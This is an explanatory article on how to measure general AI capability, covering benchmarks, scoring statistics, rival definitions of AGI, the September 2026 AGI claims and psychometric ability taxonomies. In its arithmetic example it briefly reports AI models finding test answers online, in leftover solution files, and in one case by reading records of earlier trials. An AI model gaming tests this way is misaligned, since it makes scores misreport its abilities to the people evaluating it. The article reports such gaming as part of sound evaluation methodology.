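# Measuring General AI Capability Across Domains Without Rewarding Benchmark Gaming

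## Basic ideas of capability testing

Capability testing is the practice of giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system tasks, scoring its output, and using the scores to judge what it can do. Evaluators may want to choose between products, check whether a new version improves on the old one, or find out whether a system could help a criminal break into computers. The most ambitious use is to assess general capability, which means finding out whether a system can do the whole range of mental work that people do or only parts of it. Researchers call a system that can do the whole range artificial general intelligence (AGI), and in September 2026 some people claimed that AGI had already arrived. Such a claim is hard to check because no single test covers the whole range, and developers can prepare a system for the particular tests that evaluators use.

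### Models, systems and harnesses

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Its developers choose its architecture, which is the plan of its calculations, but they do not write its behaviour rule by rule. Training sets the model's parameters, a very large number of numerical values, by running the model on many examples and adjusting the parameters a little each time to improve its predictions. These examples are called the training data. For a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, they consist largely of text and computer code, with later practice on tasks that the developer picks. If a test question and its answer appear in the training data, the model may reproduce the answer without working it out.

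People usually use an AI model as part of a system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window, standing instructions, a filter for harmful content, a search engine or a store of notes from earlier conversations. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no consistent boundary between models and systems. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes much the same distinction.

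Besides the model, the part of the system that matters most during a test is the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, and passes its outputs on. It is also called a "scaffold" or "scaffolding". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, calls this software the "agent harness" and uses "evaluation harness" for the separate infrastructure that hands out the tasks, records the attempts and grades them. A harness can make a large difference. For example, a calculator in the harness makes the system very good at long multiplication even if the model is poor at it.

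### Benchmarks, items and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems. An item may be a question with one right answer or a job, such as repairing a faulty program until it passes a set of checks. One attempt at an item is a trial, and careful evaluators run several trials per item because the same system can give different outputs each time. A grader then marks each output. The grader may be code that looks for the right number, a human expert, or another language model applying written criteria. The most common score is the percentage of items the system gets right.

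The meanings of these words also vary between documents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comprises nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a single set of test items and notes that others would call this a "benchmark".

A benchmark score depends on the harness, settings and grader as well as the model. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at the company found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so no one could have reproduced their stated results exactly. After these problems were fixed, the same model scored 95% with a less restrictive harness. Anthropic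 does not say how much of the 53-point gain came from the fixes and how much from the new harness.

### Capability and performance

A capability is something a system can do across a class of tasks, such as adding whole numbers or summarising legal contracts. Performance is what the system did on particular items, on a particular occasion, in a particular harness. Evaluators observe performance and infer capability from it, using scores that sample the system's behaviour under stated conditions.

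Inferring ability from a test result can go wrong in both directions. A system may fail at something it is able to do because the instructions were unclear or because it refused to answer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) therefore warns against treating a failed test as proof that the ability is absent. Evaluators guard against this error by trying different instructions and settings before the actual test, which they call capability elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to use items separate from those in the test, because otherwise they end up fitting the set-up to the test. A system may also succeed without the ability, by luck or by a method that the test's designers did not foresee.

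Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, set out the assumptions behind the usual practice of reporting an average. It comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations in the early twentieth century:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ the true score, and ε a random error that averages out to zero and has nothing to do with how able the test-taker is. Given enough questions, the errors cancel and the average approaches θ. For people this is a fair approximation. For AI systems, Jo and Wilson argue, it leaves out influences that are not random at all, and they write the result on item *i* as:

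φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

The term s(xᵢ) is the effect of the question's wording, r(h) is the effect of settings such as the amount of randomness in the output, and g(c) is the effect of the surrounding context, including any standing instructions. A longer test shrinks the average of ε, but it does not reduce r(h) if the same settings apply to every question, and it does little to reduce s(xᵢ) if one team wrote all the questions in one style.

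Some researchers therefore want to estimate the underlying abilities that produce a system's test results. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls this capability-oriented evaluation and contrasts it with performance-oriented evaluation, which records how well a system did on a given test. Estimates of ability can support predictions about tasks outside the test. To make them, evaluators need to know how much of the ability each test item demands, and nobody has worked that out for most existing benchmarks.

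### An example: 90% on 200 arithmetic questions

Suppose that a system answers 180 of 200 arithmetic questions correctly. How good is it at arithmetic?

If a system answers 90% of 200 test questions correctly, that figure is exact for those questions in that run. People who quote it usually mean something wider. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, separates "benchmark accuracy", which concerns only the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", which concerns the larger population of similar questions. For generalized accuracy, the 200 questions are a sample, so the standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. With 90% of answers right, the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and the standard error is 0.3/√200, or about 0.021. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly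 86% to 94%, so a rival system that scored 87% might be just as good.

Even that interval assumes that someone drew the questions at random from the population of interest, which benchmark authors rarely do. It also covers only the luck of the draw. Quite different abilities, or none, could lie behind the same 180 correct answers:

- The system guessed some of them. If every question had four options, a system that knew 173 answers and guessed the other 27 would get about 7 of those right by chance, which again makes 180.
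- It can do all 200 and slipped on 20. Jo and Wilson describe models from educational testing that give each item a "guess" probability and a "slip" probability for exactly these two cases.
- The questions were uneven. With 180 easy additions and 20 long divisions, 90% could mean perfect addition and no division whatever.
- The questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data (contamination).
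- The harness contained a calculator, or let the model write and run a short program.
- The wording happened to suit the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), accuracy on maths problems can fall significantly when someone inserts irrelevant information into the text.
- The grader made mistakes, for instance by marking "1000" wrong where the key had "1,000". The true figure would then be higher than 90%.
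- The system found the answers. Models have searched for them online and have come upon solution files that someone left in the test environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the record of earlier trials.

Several of these may be true at once, and a score of 90% isn't enough to tell which. One easy way to get more evidence is to repeat each question, as NIST's data on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, show. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on both tasks. On word problems about small tables of data, the models' results on any one question were fairly consistent, but they did much better on some questions than on others. On problems about whether an argument is logically valid, results varied less between questions, but the models were more likely to get the same question right on one trial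 and wrong on the next. That difference would matter a good deal to a user who needs dependable answers, and it can't be seen in the averages.

### From one ability to general ability

Attempts to test machines for general ability go back to 1950, when Alan Turing proposed an imitation game in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. The conversation could cover any subject, so Turing thought success would indicate general ability. Seventy years later, researchers were relying on large sets of questions with fixed scoring. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), released in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and chemistry. BIG-bench followed in 2022 with more than 200 tasks from several hundred contributors. Both benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the leading models. On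 MMLU, these models all score above 90%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A harder set of questions would separate the models again, but it would not establish generality either. Any benchmark tests some abilities and omits others. Examiners can often assume that a person has the omitted abilities, for example that someone who passes an advanced mathematics exam can also remember the previous day, but they cannot assume the same of an AI system. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) divided general intelligence into ten domains and assessed GPT-5 in each. They gave it full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Performance can also vary within what looks like one ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United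 States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

The natural remedy is to test many domains and look at all the results, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal with a different list of ten domains. Broad testing covers abilities that a narrower test would omit, but it doesn't stop developers from preparing for the tests. If there were ten domains, each with a public benchmark of 200 items, a developer could train a model on near-copies of all 2,000 items, which is very little text compared with most training data, and adjust the harness to each format. All ten scores would rise, and the results would look like those of a broadly able system. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on material very close to the tests. Burnell and colleagues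 judge existing benchmarks insufficient partly because so many of the good ones are fully public.

A test with an eleventh domain would take more work to prepare for, but its scores would still be the same kind of evidence. Some preparation is legitimate. A model that has practised on a million sums and can then solve new ones has learned arithmetic, much as a child does. Benchmark gaming occurs when preparation raises the score without improving the ability, and a developer can cause it unintentionally.

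Measuring general capability therefore requires answers to three questions:

1. Which abilities must a system have? Researchers have no widely accepted list, and a gap in the list is a gap in every result that rests on it.
2. What counts as having each of them? Someone has to choose the test, the pass mark and the people whose results serve as the comparison. An adult with a secondary education and a specialist in the subject are very different yardsticks.
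3. How can an evaluator tell an ability from preparation for its test? In the arithmetic example, this is the problem of telling a system that can add from one that has met the 200 questions before.

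## What "general" intelligence is taken to mean

Whether a list of required abilities should include knowledge of history depends on what general intelligence means. If it means the knowledge and mental abilities of an educated adult, a system that knows nothing about the Roman Empire lacks something it needs. If it means the ability to learn new things quickly, the same system may be highly intelligent but uninformed. An employer who wanted a machine to keep accounts would not need to test its knowledge of history.

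Researchers have never agreed on one meaning of "general" intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) mentions a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Five definitions with well-known supporters show how much the resulting tests can differ.

### Five definitions

Hendrycks and colleagues hold that an AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility is the breadth of a person's abilities, and proficiency is their depth. The comparison is with one such adult, so a system does not need to combine the knowledge of every cardiologist and every maritime lawyer. They leave out physical skills and the specialised know-how that employers pay for, because they want to define human-level AI, not AI that could run an economy. They reason that humans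 are the only known example of general intelligence, so they take their requirements from psychologists' research on human mental abilities. Their ten domains therefore include general knowledge, reading and reaction speed. Each domain is worth 10%, and a system needs 100% to count as AGI.

François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, objects to scoring skill in this way. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, and that the purchase tells us little about the system's intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. In outline, each task contributes:

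skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test situations differ from those in practice. Priors are the relevant information the system had before it started, and experience is the information it took in during practice. Chollet averages this quantity over different courses of practice and then over all the tasks in scope.

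Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard, starting with the same relevant knowledge, worth 100 units of information. One needs another 100 units of practice and the other needs 900. Chollet's measure divides by the sum of knowledge and practice, which is 200 for the first system and 1,000 for the second, so the first scores five times as high. Knowledge that would earn marks from Hendrycks and colleagues therefore lowers the score here if it is relevant to the task. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can find.

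Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any agent, human or not. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) equates intelligence with "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Their measure is:

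Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, such as a game or a maze. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
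- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment a weight of about one millionth, so simple environments count for far more.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

This definition doesn't list abilities. Memory or planning matters only to the extent that it earns reward. The measure also has two technical problems. K cannot be computed in general, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a contrived choice of language can make a capable agent score badly and a useless one score well, and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

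OpenAI's 2018 charter has the most practical of the five definitions, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese-language article on what would count as AGI, separates this into three conditions: the system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it with little supervision. The conditions do not include consciousness, emotion or humanlike thinking. A list of requirements based on this definition would be a list of occupations. The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether the work of nurses and bricklayers is included, so whoever compiled the list would have to decide.

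Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has argued since the 1990s that intelligence is the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By "insufficient" he means that the system has limited processing power and storage, that new tasks with deadlines can arrive at any moment, and that their content may be anything, including facts that contradict what the system has learned. Legg and Hutter's formula does not penalize computing time, so an agent could think for a thousand years before each move without lowering its score. In Wang's view, such an agent has avoided the problem that intelligence exists to solve.

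Michael Timothy Bennett, in a 2025 overview of AGI research, likewise treats intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. He proposes thinking of an AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that can adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to act on its own initiative, work out cause and effect, and balance exploration with using what it already knows. An evaluator who accepted Wang's or Bennett's view would spend less time choosing the test's subjects than deciding how much time and memory the system gets and how unfamiliar the problems are.

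### The Levels of AGI grid

All five definitions leave room for argument about how well a system must perform. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses this by separating performance, or how well a system does a task, from generality, or how many kinds of task it can do. The resulting grid has six levels of performance and two columns, narrow and general, with examples that date from 2023.

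| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that moved virtual blocks on command | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
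| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

AlphaGo played Go better than almost anyone but could do nothing else, while ChatGPT could attempt nearly any written task but did many of them poorly. Neither fits sensibly on a single scale from stupid to clever. On the grid, they differ in both performance and generality.

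"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill being tested, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate English speakers. To count as a "Competent AGI", a system must reach the second level on most cognitive tasks, and it may far exceed that level on some. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among these tasks but do not specify the full list. Evaluators must therefore choose the tasks before they can use the grid, and two evaluators with different lists could put the same system on different rows.

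### Three hard cases

Three systems that nobody is likely to build can show what a definition of general intelligence implies. The first is a lookup table that holds a suitable response to every possible sequence of inputs up to some great length. The second is superhuman in nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains but stores no lasting memories. The third can master any unfamiliar game, tool or language in an afternoon, but it has only just been switched on and knows almost nothing.

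| Definition | Giant lookup table | No lasting memory | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated adult | AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI yet |
| Efficiency in learning | Almost no intelligence | Depends on how it learned | Very intelligent |
| Reward across environments | Very high score | Reduced score | High score |
| Economically valuable work | AGI | AGI if it can do most of the work | Not AGI yet |
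| Adaptation with limited resources | Not intelligent | Adapts only briefly | Intelligent |

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of the first kind in 1981. It stores a sensible reply to every conversation that could take place within an hour or so, looks up the conversation so far, and prints the reply. It would do well in Turing's imitation game, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. Nobody could build it, because there are about 10^286 possible messages of only 200 letters and spaces, and about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

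The table would pass every test that measures only results. It would answer the questions of Hendrycks and colleagues, including those about memory, because it looks up earlier inputs along with the current one. It could also do paid work. Legg and Hutter's formula cannot separate it from any other agent with the same behaviour, since they define an agent as a rule that pairs each history with an action, and a table is one way of writing down such a rule. Its score would drop only if an interaction ran longer than its entries covered. Chollet would score it near zero, because its builders supplied all of its skill in advance and the priors in the denominator are extremely large. Wang would also reject it, because it never adapts and needs unlimited storage and complete knowledge from the start.

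This disagreement has a practical side, because a model that has memorised a benchmark is a small and affordable version of Block's table.

The system without lasting memory is closer to reality. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it 90%, and its superhuman results elsewhere could not make up the difference, because no domain can count for more than 10%. On the Levels of AGI grid, the same system might well be a Competent AGI or better, since that label requires competence at most cognitive tasks, not all of them. An opponent could reply that a system has not really learned a skill if it forgets it overnight. Whether the system meets OpenAI's definition depends on how much paid work requires memory that written notes cannot replace. For example, an accountant who forgot every client overnight but kept excellent files might still be able to do the job.

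Legg and Hutter's measure has no pass mark, so the missing memory lowers the system's score by the reward it loses wherever early events matter much later. It is unclear whether the system meets Chollet's definition. If practice and test both fit into one session, it may not need lasting memory, and nine superhuman results don't show how much training it took. The system does worse under Wang's view, because experience that leaves no trace after a session cannot help it adapt to the next one. The missing memory would be an even greater problem for Bennett's artificial scientist, which would have to rediscover its earlier results in each new session.

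Chollet and Hendrycks would swap verdicts on the fast learner. Hendrycks would give it almost no credit for general knowledge and mathematics, so it would score far below 100%, although it might pass after some months of study. Chollet would rate it highly from the first day. So would Legg and Hutter, because their agent has to find out which environment it is in, and learning quickly is useful in nearly all of those environments, while facts about Earth are no help in most. Wang explicitly distinguishes intelligence from the skills a system has at a given time, so for him an ignorant system can be intelligent. The fast learner would not yet qualify under OpenAI's charter, but it might after training.

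The better definition depends on what an evaluator wants to know. Someone who has to decide whether to release a system next week needs to know what it can do now, so the fast learner's ignorance is relevant. Someone who wants to know what the system could do after a year in a new profession should pay more attention to how it learns. The choice also affects what counts as gaming. If a developer trains a system on every common office task and the system then does all of them well in real offices, that is progress by the standard of OpenAI's charter, but it may not be by Chollet's.

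### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. Under an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, the arrival of AGI would have had contractual consequences. Brockman replied that the contract no longer depended on the term, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted from the technology site The New Stack in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He had also called it a "gray, fuzzy thing". 吴 reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained shortly before the release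 that the term was extremely vague.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more AI processors, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). It was his second such announcement of the year. TechSpot (2026) points out that he based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, which is a different kind of evidence.

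Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The quotation comes from the research firm Forrester's commentary *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which faults both men. Marcus had co-authored a definition of AGI with Hendrycks, but he referred instead to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester considers several of these tasks closer to superintelligence than to AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus complains more generally that people mistake high benchmark scores for the real-world flexibility that "general" originally referred to.

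Neither executive had specified a definition, a test or a threshold for AGI, so the AGI Society, which is associated with a research conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. It published the comparison on 10 September as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

Many of these tests go naturally with one of the five definitions. Psychometric testing, which uses the kinds of test that psychologists give to people, fits the educated adult. Nils Nilsson's employment test asks what share of human jobs a machine can do acceptably, which is close to OpenAI's idea. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's "anytime" test puts an agent into automatically generated environments, as a practical relative of Legg and Hutter's measure, and ARC-AGI grew out of Chollet's. Other tests on the list are harder to place:

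- The Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design.
- The Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine must go into an unfamiliar home and make coffee.
- The Robot Student Test, in which it must take university courses alongside people and earn a degree.
- Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, of which a system must complete at least eight to provide strong evidence of generality.

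The Society also included work on video games, robots, laboratory research and self-driving cars.

Astra's results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. The model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office procedures. The last two bear most directly on the definition in OpenAI's charter, and they were among the weaker results. But they can't establish whether Astra meets that definition, which requires a comparison with people across most valuable work. A percentage of tasks completed doesn't show whether people would have done better.

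Chollet's definition gave the claim its best support. On ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the benchmark's organisers, ARC Prize, had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The action count also leaves out what the model learned in training, which is part of the priors in Chollet's formula.

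AGI Society included evidence only from earlier GPT models on Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on various other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. It also declined to credit Astra with the computer-checked proof that OpenAI published in the same week for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The distinction matters because a company's systems may together have a range of abilities that no single one of them has.

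The Society judged that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Brockman and Huang may have had a definition in mind under which they were right, but they didn't state it, so nobody could check.

### Judging the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones thinks more test results would not have ended that argument. People who disagree about AGI often accept the same facts about what a system can do but differ over what is worth counting. Calling a system "intelligent" also expresses approval, so each side has a reason to defend its own usage. He therefore proposes a procedure for judging the definitions, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI).

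The procedure has two parts. In the first, an assessor grades a definition on five criteria for how well it can settle public disputes. This includes identifying choices the definition leaves unstated. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks", for example, doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much effort and help are allowed. The second part is an audit of the people behind the definition: who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may change it later. A company's interest in the result doesn't make its definition wrong, but it makes the company a poor choice of judge, much as a manufacturer would be if it wrote and enforced its own safety standard.

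To test the framework, Aguilera Briones grouped definitions into families by what counts as an achievement. He then used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check, against each family, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Supported |
| Place in a classification of capabilities | Not supported |
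| Profile on psychological tests | Not supported |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | Not supported |
| Economic substitution for human labour | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing workers |
| Nothing, because AGI is not a useful yes-or-no category | No verdict |

The claim uses the "well-educated adult" from the psychological approach but requires only "many" tasks instead of that approach's full set of requirements. People may therefore think a system has met the demanding standard when it has met only the easy one.

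These verdicts predate Astra, and a newer model might change some of them. Aguilera Briones also selected the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring himself. He acknowledges that the criteria reflect his own view of what a public standard should do, and that others need to apply the framework independently to find out whether they reach the same grades.

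## How lists of required abilities are drawn up

The goal "match an educated adult" is too vague to test. An evaluator has to decide whether memory is one ability or three, whether attention is an ability at all, and whether slow thinking counts as a failing. A requirement taxonomy is an organised list that settles these questions.

Researchers draw up lists of required abilities in two main ways. Psychologists who study intelligence give many tests to many people and look for scores that rise and fall together. Cognitive scientists run experiments, and study people with brain damage, to find out which mental processes can work or fail independently. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from research on test scores, while Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on cognitive science more broadly. Both lists have ten headings, but only reasoning and memory appear in both.

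### Factor analysis

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, even in subjects as different as French and music, where the marks had a correlation of 0.57. Correlations range from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.

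Factor analysis is a group of statistical methods for explaining a table of correlations by a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called factors. Suppose that 1,000 adults take four tests, with these invented results:

| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Shape puzzles | Number series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| General knowledge | 0.72 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
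| Shape puzzles | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Number series | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, as Spearman's were. If a single general ability produced them, each test would depend on that ability to some degree, called the test's loading, and the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings. Multiplying the correlation between vocabulary and general knowledge by the one between shape puzzles and number series would then give the product of all four loadings. Multiplying the correlation between vocabulary and shape puzzles by the one between general knowledge and number series would give the same product. But the first result is 0.72 × 0.56 = 0.40 and the second is 0.36 × 0.28 = 0.10, so one factor isn't enough to explain the correlations.

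Two factors are enough to reproduce all six correlations among the four tests. Suppose vocabulary and general knowledge have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on one factor, shape puzzles and number series have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on another, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. The predicted correlation between vocabulary and general knowledge is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Vocabulary and shape puzzles belong to different factors, so their predicted correlation is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. The other four predictions, calculated the same way, also match the observed correlations.

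The analyst chooses what to call these factors, perhaps "knowledge" and "reasoning". More tests would produce more factors. Since these usually correlate too, the analyst could repeat the procedure on them to extract a still more general factor, forming a hierarchy.

Factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests cover and on which people differ. If nobody includes a test of hearing, no hearing factor will emerge. If all 1,000 adults had scored full marks in vocabulary, that test would have had no correlation with anything and would have dropped out of the analysis, even though people need vocabulary. A factor also describes how people compare with one another, which is not the same as identifying a working part of anyone's mind. Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed that tests would correlate positively even without a general ability if each drew on a sample of many small,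 independent mental processes.

### CHC theory

Psychologists who used these methods disagreed for decades about the number of factors. Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities in 1938, and Joy Paul Guilford later arrived at 150. Raymond Cattell proposed two in 1941: fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, which is what they have learned. The factors in the invented table roughly match Cattell's two. His student John Horn added further broad abilities, such as visual processing, auditory processing and speed. In 1993 John Carroll published an analysis of more than 460 data sets and arranged the results in three levels, with many narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones in the middle, and general ability, or *g*, at the top.

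Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines this work, though the three men never agreed on a joint theory. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the test author Richard Woodcock negotiated the name with Horn and Carroll in 1999 so that teams working on two intelligence tests could refer to their shared model. Horn regarded *g* as a statistical abstraction that corresponded to nothing in the brain. Carroll thought it might have a biological basis but admitted it could be a "mathematical artifact". Both were unhappy that the label made them seem to agree, and McGrew, who worked with both, now recommends the plural "CHC theories".

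Their dispute concerned the top of the hierarchy. AI researchers mostly want the broad abilities in the middle, but psychologists are still revising those too. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight broad abilities, with more than 80 narrow abilities below them. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* gives 17 broad abilities, and according to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, leading CHC experts see support for perhaps as many as 20.

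In a 2019 special issue of *Applied Measurement in Education*, Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom challenged CHC on empirical, clinical and policy grounds. John Wasserman's commentary collected the main complaints: CHC explains little, it makes no testable predictions, independent researchers have not consistently reproduced its factors, and nobody has shown that it helps to identify or teach children with learning disorders. But CHC may not need to explain abilities. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* relies on it only to classify them.

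The critics also say the evidence is circular, because psychologists designed the Woodcock–Johnson intelligence tests to fit the theory and then cited scores from those tests as support for it. McGrew, who co-wrote the tests, accepts this criticism for the early years but considers it out of date. He cites a later analysis of six test batteries and more than 3,900 people that supported CHC's classification of 65 out of 66 tests. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, however, almost all major one-to-one intelligence tests now follow CHC in their design, so agreement between several of them is not fully independent evidence.

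### The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues

Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, chose CHC because they consider it the best-supported model of human intelligence and because psychologists have already written tests for its abilities. Their ten domains are:

| Domain | Examples |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, understanding a document, composing a paragraph, correcting English |
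| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, working out what someone else believes |
| Working memory | Reversing a list of numbers, comparing two tunes, following a long film |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation, a story, or the exact wording of an address |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing many uses for a pencil, stating facts without inventing any |
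| Visual processing | Recognising objects, rotating shapes mentally, generating pictures |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally, keeping a beat |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal, moving a mouse pointer |

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues' domains leave out smell, touch and bodily movement, which CHC includes. Some of their items, such as making a short video on request, have no counterpart in tests for people.

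Their separation of storing memories from retrieving them matches the newer version of CHC. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* reports that psychologists have divided what was one broad ability into learning efficiency and retrieval fluency, because the evidence suggested two distinct abilities. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) makes the same split but calls it an analytic choice and says that CHC treats the two as one broad ability, which was true of the older version.

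### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues drew on experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Studies of patients can show that two abilities are separate even when healthy people's scores do not. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that people with amnesia could learn to read mirror-reversed words and keep the skill, although they struggled to remember new facts. Partly because of findings like this, the DeepMind list treats learning a skill as a separate form of learning.

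The team calls its domains "faculties". Eight are basic, and two are composite, meaning that they require several of the others at once. The appendix divides them into more specific abilities:

| Faculty | Examples |
|---|---|
| Perception | Detecting edges, recognising a speaker, understanding text |
| Generation | Producing speech, code, mouse movements or inner thoughts |
| Attention | Ignoring distractions, noticing an unexpected change |
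| Learning | Forming concepts, learning from rewards or by watching others |
| Memory | Retaining facts, events and skills, remembering to buy milk, discarding outdated information |
| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, analogy, finding the likeliest explanation |
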